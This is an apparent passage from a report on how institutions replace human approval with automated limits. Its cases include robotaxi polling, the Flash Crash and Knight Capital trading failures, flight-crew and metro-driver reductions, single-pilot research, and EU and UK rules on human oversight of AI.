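| Cruise accident, October 2023 | Afraid to ride (AAA) | 68% (January 2023) | 66% (early 2024) | −2 |
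| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Oppose driverless taxis locally (YouGov) | 58% (September 2025) | 51% (May 2026) | −7 |

Fear clearly rose only after the Uber crash, in which a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported a ten-point increase about two months later. With samples of about 1,000 drivers, chance alone could produce a change of roughly four points, so most of the increase was probably real.

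The crash may not have caused all of the rise in fear. Fear had fallen by 15 points earlier in 2017, and Korosec (2018), in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, presents this decline as the beginning of a trend led by millennials. But if the late-2017 reading was unusually low, fear would have risen again without any crash. The average of the two 2017 readings is about 70%, three points below the figure after the crash. A fair estimate of the crash's effect is therefore between three and ten points.

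Opinion can also shift this much without a single dramatic accident. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than after the Uber crash. Teslarati reports that Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive research, had not expected so large an increase. Many drivers may have confused partially automated cars with driverless ones. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in the 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. News of crashes involving partial automation could therefore have made them more afraid of driverless cars.

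Recovery from these setbacks seems to take years. Fear was still above 70% a year after the Uber crash, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The drop to 54% in 2021 may not have been a recovery, because it coincided with the surge in unsure answers. The two years after the 2023 peak are a better guide. Fear fell from 68% to about 60% in that time, or four points a year. At that pace, a ten-point setback would last about two and a half years, though sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from a year and a half to a decade.

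The national series shows no effect from the Cruise accident. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*, AAA's 2024 release, mentions recent incidents as a source of concern, but fear was slightly lower than the year before. Fear was already so high that the people most likely to react to the accident may have been afraid before it. In San Francisco, where the accident happened, any loss of support had more than reversed by July 2025. The GrowSF series has no poll between the accident and that date, so the loss could have been large and brief, or there may have been none.

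During the December 2025 blackout, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's intersections because they could not cope without working traffic lights. Some months later, the *Chronicle*'s poll still found more than twice as many voters with positive views as negative ones, and worry in the West declined. In the same period, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica and another drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, after which the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles.

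One likely reason is that a car blocking an intersection is a nuisance, whereas the Uber car killed someone. San Franciscans could also weigh the blackout against years of ordinary trips, and in the trust model described earlier, a failure after a long good record barely lowers trust. In 2018, hardly anyone had such a record, so a single news story could lower trust much more.

YouGov may also have polled too late to detect a reaction. AAA polled drivers within about two months of the Uber crash, but YouGov's next published round came more than four months after the blackout. A five-point fall that faded by spring would not appear in these figures. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026, although more of them were considering using it over the same period.

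## How trading moved from approving orders to setting limits

A trading firm, unlike a robotaxi passenger, is responsible for what its software does. Trading firms automated their work before drivers or programmers did, and regulators have reconstructed the firms' worst failures almost minute by minute.

### From the trading floor to the matching engine

On the floor of a futures exchange, people handled an order at every step. A customer phoned a broker, a clerk passed the order to a trader in the pit, and the trader shouted and signaled until another trader took the other side. Any of them could question an order that looked wrong.

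The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) describes how software handles an order instead. A pension fund that wants to sell a large holding enters the total into an execution program. The program splits this "parent order" into many small "child orders" and chooses the size and timing of each. The exchange's matching engine then pairs each child order with a buyer's order. All this can take a few milliseconds, and usually nobody looks at a child order before it trades.

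At one group of exchanges, the round-trip time for a trade fell from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 milliseconds in 2011. In the two seconds a person might need to approve one order, the system could complete almost 500 round trips, one after another.

### How fast the automated share rose

In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2012) studied EBS, an electronic platform on which banks trade currencies with one another. EBS first allowed algorithmic trading in 2003 and recorded whether a person or a computer entered each instruction. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of euro-dollar trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading. The euro-dollar share had grown from zero by an average of about 14 percentage points a year.

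That figure overstates how much trading people had handed over to computers, because it includes trades with a person on one side. Computers were on both sides of only 10% to 15% of euro-dollar volume. They therefore did about 36% of all the buying and selling, a share that had risen by roughly 9 points a year.

For futures, Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, give the automated share of volume in two successive two-year periods.

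| Futures on | Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 45.8% | 59.5% | 13.7 | 0.55 |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 13.5 | 0.57 |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 9.0 | 0.38 |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| Equities | 71.6% | 73.7% | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | 1.7 | 0.12 |

Automation grew fastest where it had been least common, and the log-odds too rose much more slowly in the most automated markets.

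Older figures also suggest that the growth of automation slowed. In early 2010, automated systems accounted for 51% of trading in E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 stock index, and 69% in euro futures. If those contracts were typical of equity and currency futures, the log-odds rose by about 0.15 a year until the first period in the table, then by only about 0.06 a year. At the earlier pace, the share for equities would have reached 78% in 2016–2018 instead of 74%. The comparison is rough, partly because the two sets of figures may define automation differently. CME Group, the exchange company that supplied the 2010 figures, did not count traders who used some automation but entered most orders by hand.

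A few high-frequency firms, which use very fast connections to make huge numbers of trades, accounted for an estimated 70% of US stock trading volume in 2009, according to Clark (2010) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

These shares can rise without any trader changing habits if firms that are already automated trade more. Haynes and Roberts could not tell how much of the growth came from those firms and how much from people who had switched to automation.

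Some investors may have gone back to trading by hand. Among small traders, the automated share fell in many products, though this may also be because small automated traders had grown into large ones. Futures on the Nasdaq-100 stock index became less automated overall, even as their volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

### Where the human checks went

According to the CFTC, manual controls in many cases moved "upstream" to the design of trading systems and "downstream" to their management. Before a program runs, people test it, decide what market conditions it must handle and set limits on what it may do. A maximum order size stops an order with three extra zeros. A price collar rejects orders far from the current price, and a message throttle caps how many messages a program can send in a given time.

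While the program runs, people watch for alarms and can use a kill switch, which cancels all of the program's open orders and blocks new ones until someone authorized lets trading resume.

A limit applies to every order, whereas a person checking orders gets tired. But it catches only the kind of mistake its designers had in mind. A maximum order size of 10,000 shares will stop an order for a million shares, but stopping a program that sends an order for 100 shares 10,000 times requires another limit on the total.

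Competition also gives firms a reason to relax their checks, whether or not anyone has grown used to the software, because each check before a trade delays it. An industry group noted in 2010 that trading firms were negotiating over these checks with the clearing firms that guarantee their trades. The CFTC warned of a "competitive race to the bottom".

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the Flash Crash together and published their staffs' report that September. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

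This rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts traded in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then began passing contracts back and forth and volume tripled, it would try to sell 2,700, even if there were no more real buyers than before. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both manual orders and programs that did take price and time into account.

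Major stock indices fell more than 5% within minutes, and the fall spread from futures to individual stocks. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME Group stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The people running the sale therefore had about 13 minutes to stop it before the exchange's software intervened. Nobody could have judged each child order in that time, but someone watching the price could have noticed the mistake in the program's design and switched it off.

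Staff at other firms did intervene, which may have made matters worse. Many trading systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that people could decide whether it was safe to continue. Some firms then cut back their trading or withdrew, which was prudent for each of them but left fewer buyers. Certain stocks briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made far from the stocks' prices just before the crash.

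CME Group maintained that its markets had functioned properly. The five-second pause supports that view, but the exchange's other controls had allowed a sale that nobody was adjusting in response to price.

### Trading halts and limits required by law

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses in trading for individual stocks. The first version paused trading when a stock's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, as Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* explains. In May 2012 the SEC approved a mechanism called "limit up-limit down", which exchanges began to introduce in April 2013. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $50, the stock could trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Separate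 rules halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close.

A trading halt gives people time to make judgments they cannot make at machine speed, but it can also push trading elsewhere. The Bank of England identified pauses at CME Group as a possible reason the British pound's sudden fall in October 2016 was so severe, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*.

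Unlike trading halts, which apply to a market, the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to firms. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have automated controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify compliance each year. The rule makes people responsible for the limits and for checking that they work, without requiring anyone to approve orders.

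European rules also emphasize testing. In December 2011, the European Securities and Markets Authority issued guidelines calling for firms to test algorithms before using them, including under stressed market conditions. Germany passed a law in 2013 that also required high-frequency traders to hold a license. Since January 2018, MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has required firms that trade by algorithm to set trading limits and to test and monitor their systems.

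### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly 10% of trading in US-listed stocks, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router, the program that split parent orders into child orders, still contained code called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Orders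 with that setting therefore activated the old code on the eighth server, where the counter no longer stopped it.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. This does not show habituation, because there is no sign that staff had ever paid attention to such messages.

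After the market opened, 212 customer orders activated the faulty code. Over the next 45 minutes, they led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. If a person took two seconds to approve each trade, keeping up would have taken about 3,000 people working without a break.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

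The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up at an even pace, the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Only an automatic block could have acted that quickly. But if the losses also built up evenly, staff could have avoided almost 90% of them by disconnecting the router after five minutes.

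The CFTC cites a report that about 40 minutes passed before humans intervened. The SEC's more detailed account suggests that people were trying to intervene much earlier but chose to diagnose the fault before shutting the system down. So besides having a kill switch, staff need to know that they are allowed, and expected, to use it before they understand the problem.

SEC (2013) announced in October that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. In September 2013, the CFTC asked the public whether futures markets needed further safeguards, such as kill switches. Its chairman later backed a formal proposal in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*, but the commission withdrew it in 2020 in favor of broader principles.

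### Did oversight erode or change form?

The evidence suggests that oversight of automated trading has changed form. People have largely stopped approving single orders, and automated limits do part of that job better because they can screen every order. Even an attentive person could not have kept up with Knight's router. Trading halts have also returned some decisions to people by slowing the market down.

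The evidence that oversight eroded comes from the reviews of controls that were supposed to replace order approval. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the market access rule, but its assessment never considered whether the router might malfunction. The chief executive signed a certification without noticing that it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. A firm can neglect its limits for years and see no ill effects until something goes wrong, whereas a floor trader who stopped checking orders would probably have been found out within days.

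Regulation also lagged behind practice. Automated systems already handled about half of E-mini trading in early 2010, but the CFTC did not require clearing firms to use automated screening for automated orders until April 2012. Many firms and exchanges had their own limits before then, but for at least two years much of the protection depended on what each firm chose to do.

Oversight of trading therefore seems to have changed form and, at some firms, weakened. There is no measure of how closely firms supervised their systems before and after automation, so nobody can say which effect was larger across the market. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that algorithms have improved many measures of how well markets work in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress. An average over ordinary days would miss much of the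 harm from weak supervision.

### What trading firms did after losses

Trading firms mostly kept their algorithms after losses, despite the algorithm aversion found in experiments. The automated share of trading was 51% for E-mini futures just before the Flash Crash and almost 72% for equity futures as a whole in 2014–2016. Reliance may have dipped for a few weeks in between, but the crash did not reverse the trend. Firms that returned to manual trading would have had to compete with faster rivals, so the continued use of algorithms is weak evidence of how much firms trusted them.

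Losses led firms to add checks, though sometimes very narrow ones. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

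Another firm, Infinium Capital Management, had repeated malfunctions with the same trading system. Exchanges fined it a total of $850,000 in 2011 for poor supervision, including a case in which it launched a system after limited testing. These cases do not represent trading firms in general, because regulators and exchanges chose to punish them, but they show that a firm may not check more thoroughly even after a failure.

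### How far trading resembles other uses of AI

Trading is unusually well suited to replacing human approval with limits. A firm can measure its exposure in dollars or shares and have software compare it with a limit thousands of times a second. There is no such number for whether a coding agent is about to delete the wrong files, so an automated check has to judge what the user wanted. Anthropic's classifier sometimes got this wrong.

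Traders also learn of their losses quickly. Knight's mistake showed up in its accounts within minutes and soon led to a nine-figure loss. By contrast, a wrong medical summary or a security flaw in generated code may go unnoticed for months.

Exchanges can also halt a market for everyone and sometimes cancel trades, as they did after the Flash Crash. Even in trading, this protection is incomplete, since Knight still had to bear its loss. If an AI agent leaks a password or sends a private document to the wrong person, nobody may be able to undo it, and agents' actions usually don't all pass through a central exchange.

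## How institutions remove the human supervisor

Trading firms could remove human approval of orders by changing their own software. Removing the driver from a train or the flight engineer from a cockpit usually requires the consent of managers, unions and regulators, and has often taken decades.

A private habit of skipping checks may become an institution's rule in five steps. People skip a check that the rules require, and no harm follows. Somebody then works out how much the check adds to wages or delays the work. A company runs a trial, usually with the supervisor present but idle. If the trial goes well, an employer or regulator makes lighter supervision the default or grants an exemption, and lawmakers may later rewrite the rule to match. The change to Claude Code's default came close to this order, since many users had already exempted commands from approval. Most other cases skip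 or reorder steps.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the first step its best-known name, "normalization of deviance", in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol analyzed the damage and concluded that the remaining safety margin was sufficient. As shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to expect some damage, and slightly worse damage no longer alarmed them.

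The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in weather colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but by the 3/n rule, that record excluded only failure rates above about 12%.

Vaughan's account shows that a group can lower its standards through a series of small, reasonable-looking decisions and mistake a run of good luck for proof of safety. It is weaker support for claims about people who break rules in private. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures. The engineers also examined each anomaly and wrote down their reasons, which someone who approves an agent's commands unread does not do.

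The Challenger case involved neither automation nor the removal of a supervisor. Vaughan studied one decision that ended in disaster, so her book cannot show how often normalization ends badly or how fast it happens. Institutions would also relax after repeated success if relaxing were justified, as it seems to have been when airlines stopped using a third crew member in the cockpit.

### Elevators and trains

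For four jobs, the table gives the time between the first working machine and the first regular service without the person. It lists new and existing metro lines separately.

| Person removed | Machine first did the job | Regular service without the person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operator in a large office building | 1890s (small buildings) | 1950 (Dallas) | about 55 years |
| Third crew member on United's Boeing 737s | 1967 (certified for two) | 1981 | 14 years |
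| Driver on a new metro line | 1962 (New York trial) | 1983 (Lille) | 21 years |
| Driver on an existing metro line | 1962 (New York trial) | 2010 (Nuremberg) | 48 years |
| Safety driver in a Waymo car | 2015 (one ride) | 2020 (Phoenix) | 5 years |

These gaps depend heavily on what counts as a working machine. The push-button elevators of the 1890s answered one call at a time, which suited a house but not an office tower. By the 1920s, cars in some tall buildings could stop level with the floor automatically, so the operator mostly pressed buttons and minded the doors. Elevators could run automatically as a busy group only from around 1950, when an office tower in Dallas opened without operators, so the gap almost disappears if it is measured from then.

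By then, the financial case for replacing elevator operators had become much stronger. In September 1945, about 15,000 building workers in New York, including elevator operators, went on strike and brought much of the city's business to a halt. Manufacturers also reassured nervous passengers with emergency telephones and stop buttons. Operators disappeared from most American buildings over the next few decades. The technology for tall buildings was unfinished for most of the time before operators were replaced, although people often blame the delay on irrational fear.

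Trains are a better example of keeping a person on board after a machine could do the driving. In 1962, New York began running an automatic train on a short shuttle line, with a motorman on board to satisfy the union. A fire destroyed the train two years later. London's Victoria line has had automatic driving since it opened in 1968, but each train still carries an operator, who handles the doors and takes over if something fails.

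Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983. Because the line was new, the city had no drivers to displace and could build platform barriers from the start. In 2010, Nuremberg became the first city to fully convert an existing line. Paris finished converting its oldest line in 2012, which required installing platform doors in stations more than a century old, and moved the line's drivers to other work. The 27 years between Lille and Nuremberg therefore reflect construction costs and labor relations as well as caution about the technology.

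### The third crew member

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel and other systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the American dispute over this job to the 1940s.

| Year | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | The DC-6 enters service with a cockpit for two | Fewer |
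| 1948 | A federal rule requires a flight engineer on aircraft over 80,000 pounds | More |
| 1965 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drops the weight rule and certifies the DC-9 for two | Fewer |
| 1967 | The FAA certifies the Boeing 737 for two | Fewer |
| 1970 | Arbitrators require three on United's 737s | More |
| 1976 | Frontier's pilots accept two on the 737 | Fewer |
| 1979 | Wien's pilots end a strike and accept two | Fewer |
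| 1981 | A presidential task force finds two safe on new jets | Fewer |

Crew requirements became stricter before they were relaxed. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry in 1947 after a series of crashes of four-engine aircraft, and the 1948 rule required a third crew member in cockpits designed for two. Counting from the DC-6, it took 34 years to remove that crew member, but the later jets were so different that the 14 years for United's 737s is a fairer figure.

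The law also changed well before practice did. From 1965, FAA rules based crew size on workload instead of aircraft weight, but union contracts and arbitration kept a third crew member in the cockpit at several airlines. United received its first 737 in February 1968 and flew the type with three-person crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. *Aviation's Safeguard*, the Air Line Pilots Association's own history, attributes the three-person crew to a Boeing requirement influenced by union policy. The task force's chronology contradicts this, since the 737 had federal approval for a two-person crew from the start.

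The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan set up the task force in March 1981, after a deal with the pilots' union averted a walkout. Its three members had 120 days to decide whether the FAA had been right to approve a new version of the DC-9 for a cockpit crew of two, and whether two would be enough on the coming Boeing 757 and 767.

The union argued that a third person could help the pilots when workload peaked, watch for other aircraft, and cover for a pilot who fell ill. It also argued that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that the systems had proved reliable and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

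Accident studies conflicted. Boeing found that jets with two-member crews had a better accident record than jets with three-member crews. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines objected that Boeing had selected accidents in a way that favored two-member crews, and he found the opposite when he used the official causes. The task force compiled its own data and concluded that the record of two-member crews was at least as good as that of three-member crews.

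In 1980, aircraft with two-member crews made 42% of scheduled passenger departures, or about 1.7 million flights, and none had a fatal accident. By the 3/n rule, this excludes, with 95% confidence, a fatal accident rate above about one in 560,000 flights. Three-member crews also had no fatal accidents that year, so the 1980 figures don't show which crew size was safer. The task force had stronger evidence in the longer record, because two-member crews had been flying jets in the United States since the mid-1960s, and so it could judge them on past performance instead of a forecast.

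McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots used to flying in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two saw no difference. This came from conversations rather than a survey, but it suggests that pilots' opinions depended more on the crew size they were used to than on the danger. A norm can therefore gain supporters simply by taking effect, because every pilot who moves to a smaller crew gets used to it.

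### Safety drivers in robotaxis

Waymo, then a project at Google, gave a blind man a ride alone on public roads in Austin in 2015. Two years later it began testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, but when it launched a paid service there in 2018, it put safety drivers back in the cars that carried customers. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. The five years between the Austin ride and that service are short compared with the other gaps in the table, but the project had been running since 2009, and Waymo still repeats the steps in each new city, starting with employees at the wheel.

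Tesla moved faster. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. By January 2026 it had begun offering rides there with no employee on board in some of its cars. Texas did not yet require a state permit for such rides. California did, and Tesla still had people at the wheel there in early 2026. The difference between the two states shows that when a company removes the supervisor depends on the rules as well as the technology.

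Even without a safety driver, Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in ambiguous situations. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, too many requests arrived at once. More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to the local transportation authority, SFCTA. At least 63 had to be retrieved in person, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had for each car.

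That ratio matters because a safety driver is always available to one car, whereas remote staff are shared. Suppose each car needs help for one minute in every 200. One person could then support 100 cars and be busy half the time. If a blackout makes every car need two minutes of help at once, the last car waits more than three hours. A company could cut its remote staff for years without any visible effect on an ordinary day, and passengers would see an empty driver's seat however many remote staff there were.

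### One pilot during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed cutting cockpit crews further. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise phase of a long flight while the other slept. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether extended minimum-crew operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

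*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. European rules already let a pilot take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, but the proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) would leave the other pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time.

The lone pilot would have nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulator scenario, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error was discovered only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. According to earlier research, people may also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. No such effect on crews' performance appeared in the simulator sessions, but they had few participants.

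Illness is another problem with having only one pilot. An average copilot notices within about 90 seconds that a colleague has become incapacitated, and the researchers found no sensor system that could recognize the signs as well as a person. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in, although healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between visits to the toilet.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (June 2025) reported EASA's conclusion that, with current cockpit designs, a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not establish that flying with one pilot is unsafe, and researchers could not assess some planned systems because manufacturers had not shared the details. But it was up to those who wanted to remove a pilot to show that safety would be equivalent, and they had not done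 so.

The agency did not rule the idea out. It wants manufacturers to first try new cockpit aids, such as alertness monitoring, on ordinary two-pilot flights and collect data. This is the trial step, with the supervisor still present. If those flights go well for ten years, the case for one pilot will look much stronger than it does now, even though the second pilot may be part of the reason they went well.

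The financial case was also weak. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for more automation and training, and saw no economic gain unless regulators also let crews work longer. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says longer working hours are the purpose of the idea. If so, airlines have little reason to want the change unless regulators also relax the limits on those hours.

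### What keeps a person in place

Unions have mostly delayed the removal of human supervisors rather than prevented it. They kept a third crew member in United's 737 cockpits for 13 years, and in 2005 an arbitrator stopped New York's transit agency from running trains on an automated subway line without a conductor. Their influence on Europe's decision to pause single-pilot certification is harder to judge. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) says the pause followed strong union opposition, whereas EASA gives only technical reasons. Both accounts could be true, and a union with a financial interest can also be right about safety. The 1981 task force decided against the pilots' union but credited it with raising problems that deserved attention regardless of crew size.

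Liability can affect when a company removes the human supervisor. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A firm may therefore want to keep someone to take the blame, even if that person can do little to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Without a driver, responsibility falls more clearly on the company, which gives it a reason to keep one until the system is reliable.

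Institutions are slower to remove human supervisors when a failure would be rare but catastrophic, because trials cannot easily rule such failures out. Showing that fatal failures happen less than once per million flights would take about three million flights without one. No regulator could approve a trial that large without already believing the arrangement was safe. Airlines avoided this problem in 1981 because smaller jets had already built up a record with two pilots. Waymo reduces it by driving many miles in one city, with and without safety drivers, before moving to the next. Large airliners with one pilot at the controls have no comparable record.

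Public visibility probably also matters. Passengers notice an empty driver's seat, and crashes make the news, so companies and regulators have to justify removing the person. Hardly anyone outside a company notices when it changes a software setting or stops having staff read automated decisions. The move to automatic approval in most Claude apps took about ten weeks, far less than any gap in the table. Visibility cannot fully explain the difference, because software is also much quicker to change than trains and its mistakes are usually less deadly.

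### Legal duties of human oversight

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider the second check disproportionate can waive it for police and border authorities.

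The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties when it took effect in July 2026, six days before most of them would have started to apply.

| | Before | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of Article 14 | In the 2024 Act | Unchanged |
| Start for uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Start for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
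| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | Under machinery law |

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks no amendments, so its wording has not been weakened. But the delay may permanently exempt more systems. Systems already on the market when the duties start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, and the new dates extend it to products that reach the market during the additional 12 to 16 months. A company that sells a hiring system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly may never have to meet Article 14.

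Two other changes narrow the law's scope. The new definition of a safety component leaves out AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, so fewer systems will count as high-risk. AI in machinery will no longer fall directly under Article 14, although lawmakers intend the machinery rules to include corresponding requirements later.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates, supports this. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. On that reading, lawmakers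 have postponed a norm without abandoning it, though a second postponement is now easier to imagine.

Article 14's effect once it applies is also uncertain. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias falls mainly on providers, although working conditions at the organization using the system also cause it. The paper also argues that courts will find the duty hard to enforce. Mitchell and colleagues add that such frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. Developers who knew of agents' security problems were no more careful than others, so warnings about automation bias may not help much.

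The United Kingdom has gone further and relaxed the ban itself. Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation generally prohibited significant decisions about a person without human involvement, unless the person consented, a contract made the decision necessary or a law authorized it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article, and since February 5, 2026, organizations have been free to make most such decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

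The safeguards require that people be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The stricter rule still applies to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, according to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that people would lose an existing right for all other decisions.

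In practice, human review moves from before the decision to after it. A lender could now let software reject a loan application with no employee involved, as long as the applicant can then ask for an employee to review it. If 2% of rejected applicants ask, employees see only those rejections and none of the loans that the software wrongly approved. Those who ask may also be the most confident or best informed, so the cases reviewed would not be representative of the software's errors.

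The new Act defines the human role more clearly than before. A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so an employer cannot avoid the safeguards by having somebody click "approve" without looking. However, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of British law that covers the police, gives them this power explicitly. They could relax or tighten the standard again without passing another Act.

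### Tightening after failures

Institutions also add supervision, most often after a public failure. The 1948 cockpit rule followed a series of crashes, and the limits on automated trading became stricter after the Flash Crash. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after the pedestrian accident in October 2023, and the company put safety drivers in its cars when it resumed automated driving in 2024. But a failure does not always lead to more supervision. After the San Francisco blackout, officials held a hearing and Waymo apologized, retrained staff and adjusted its software, but its cars kept carrying passengers without safety drivers.

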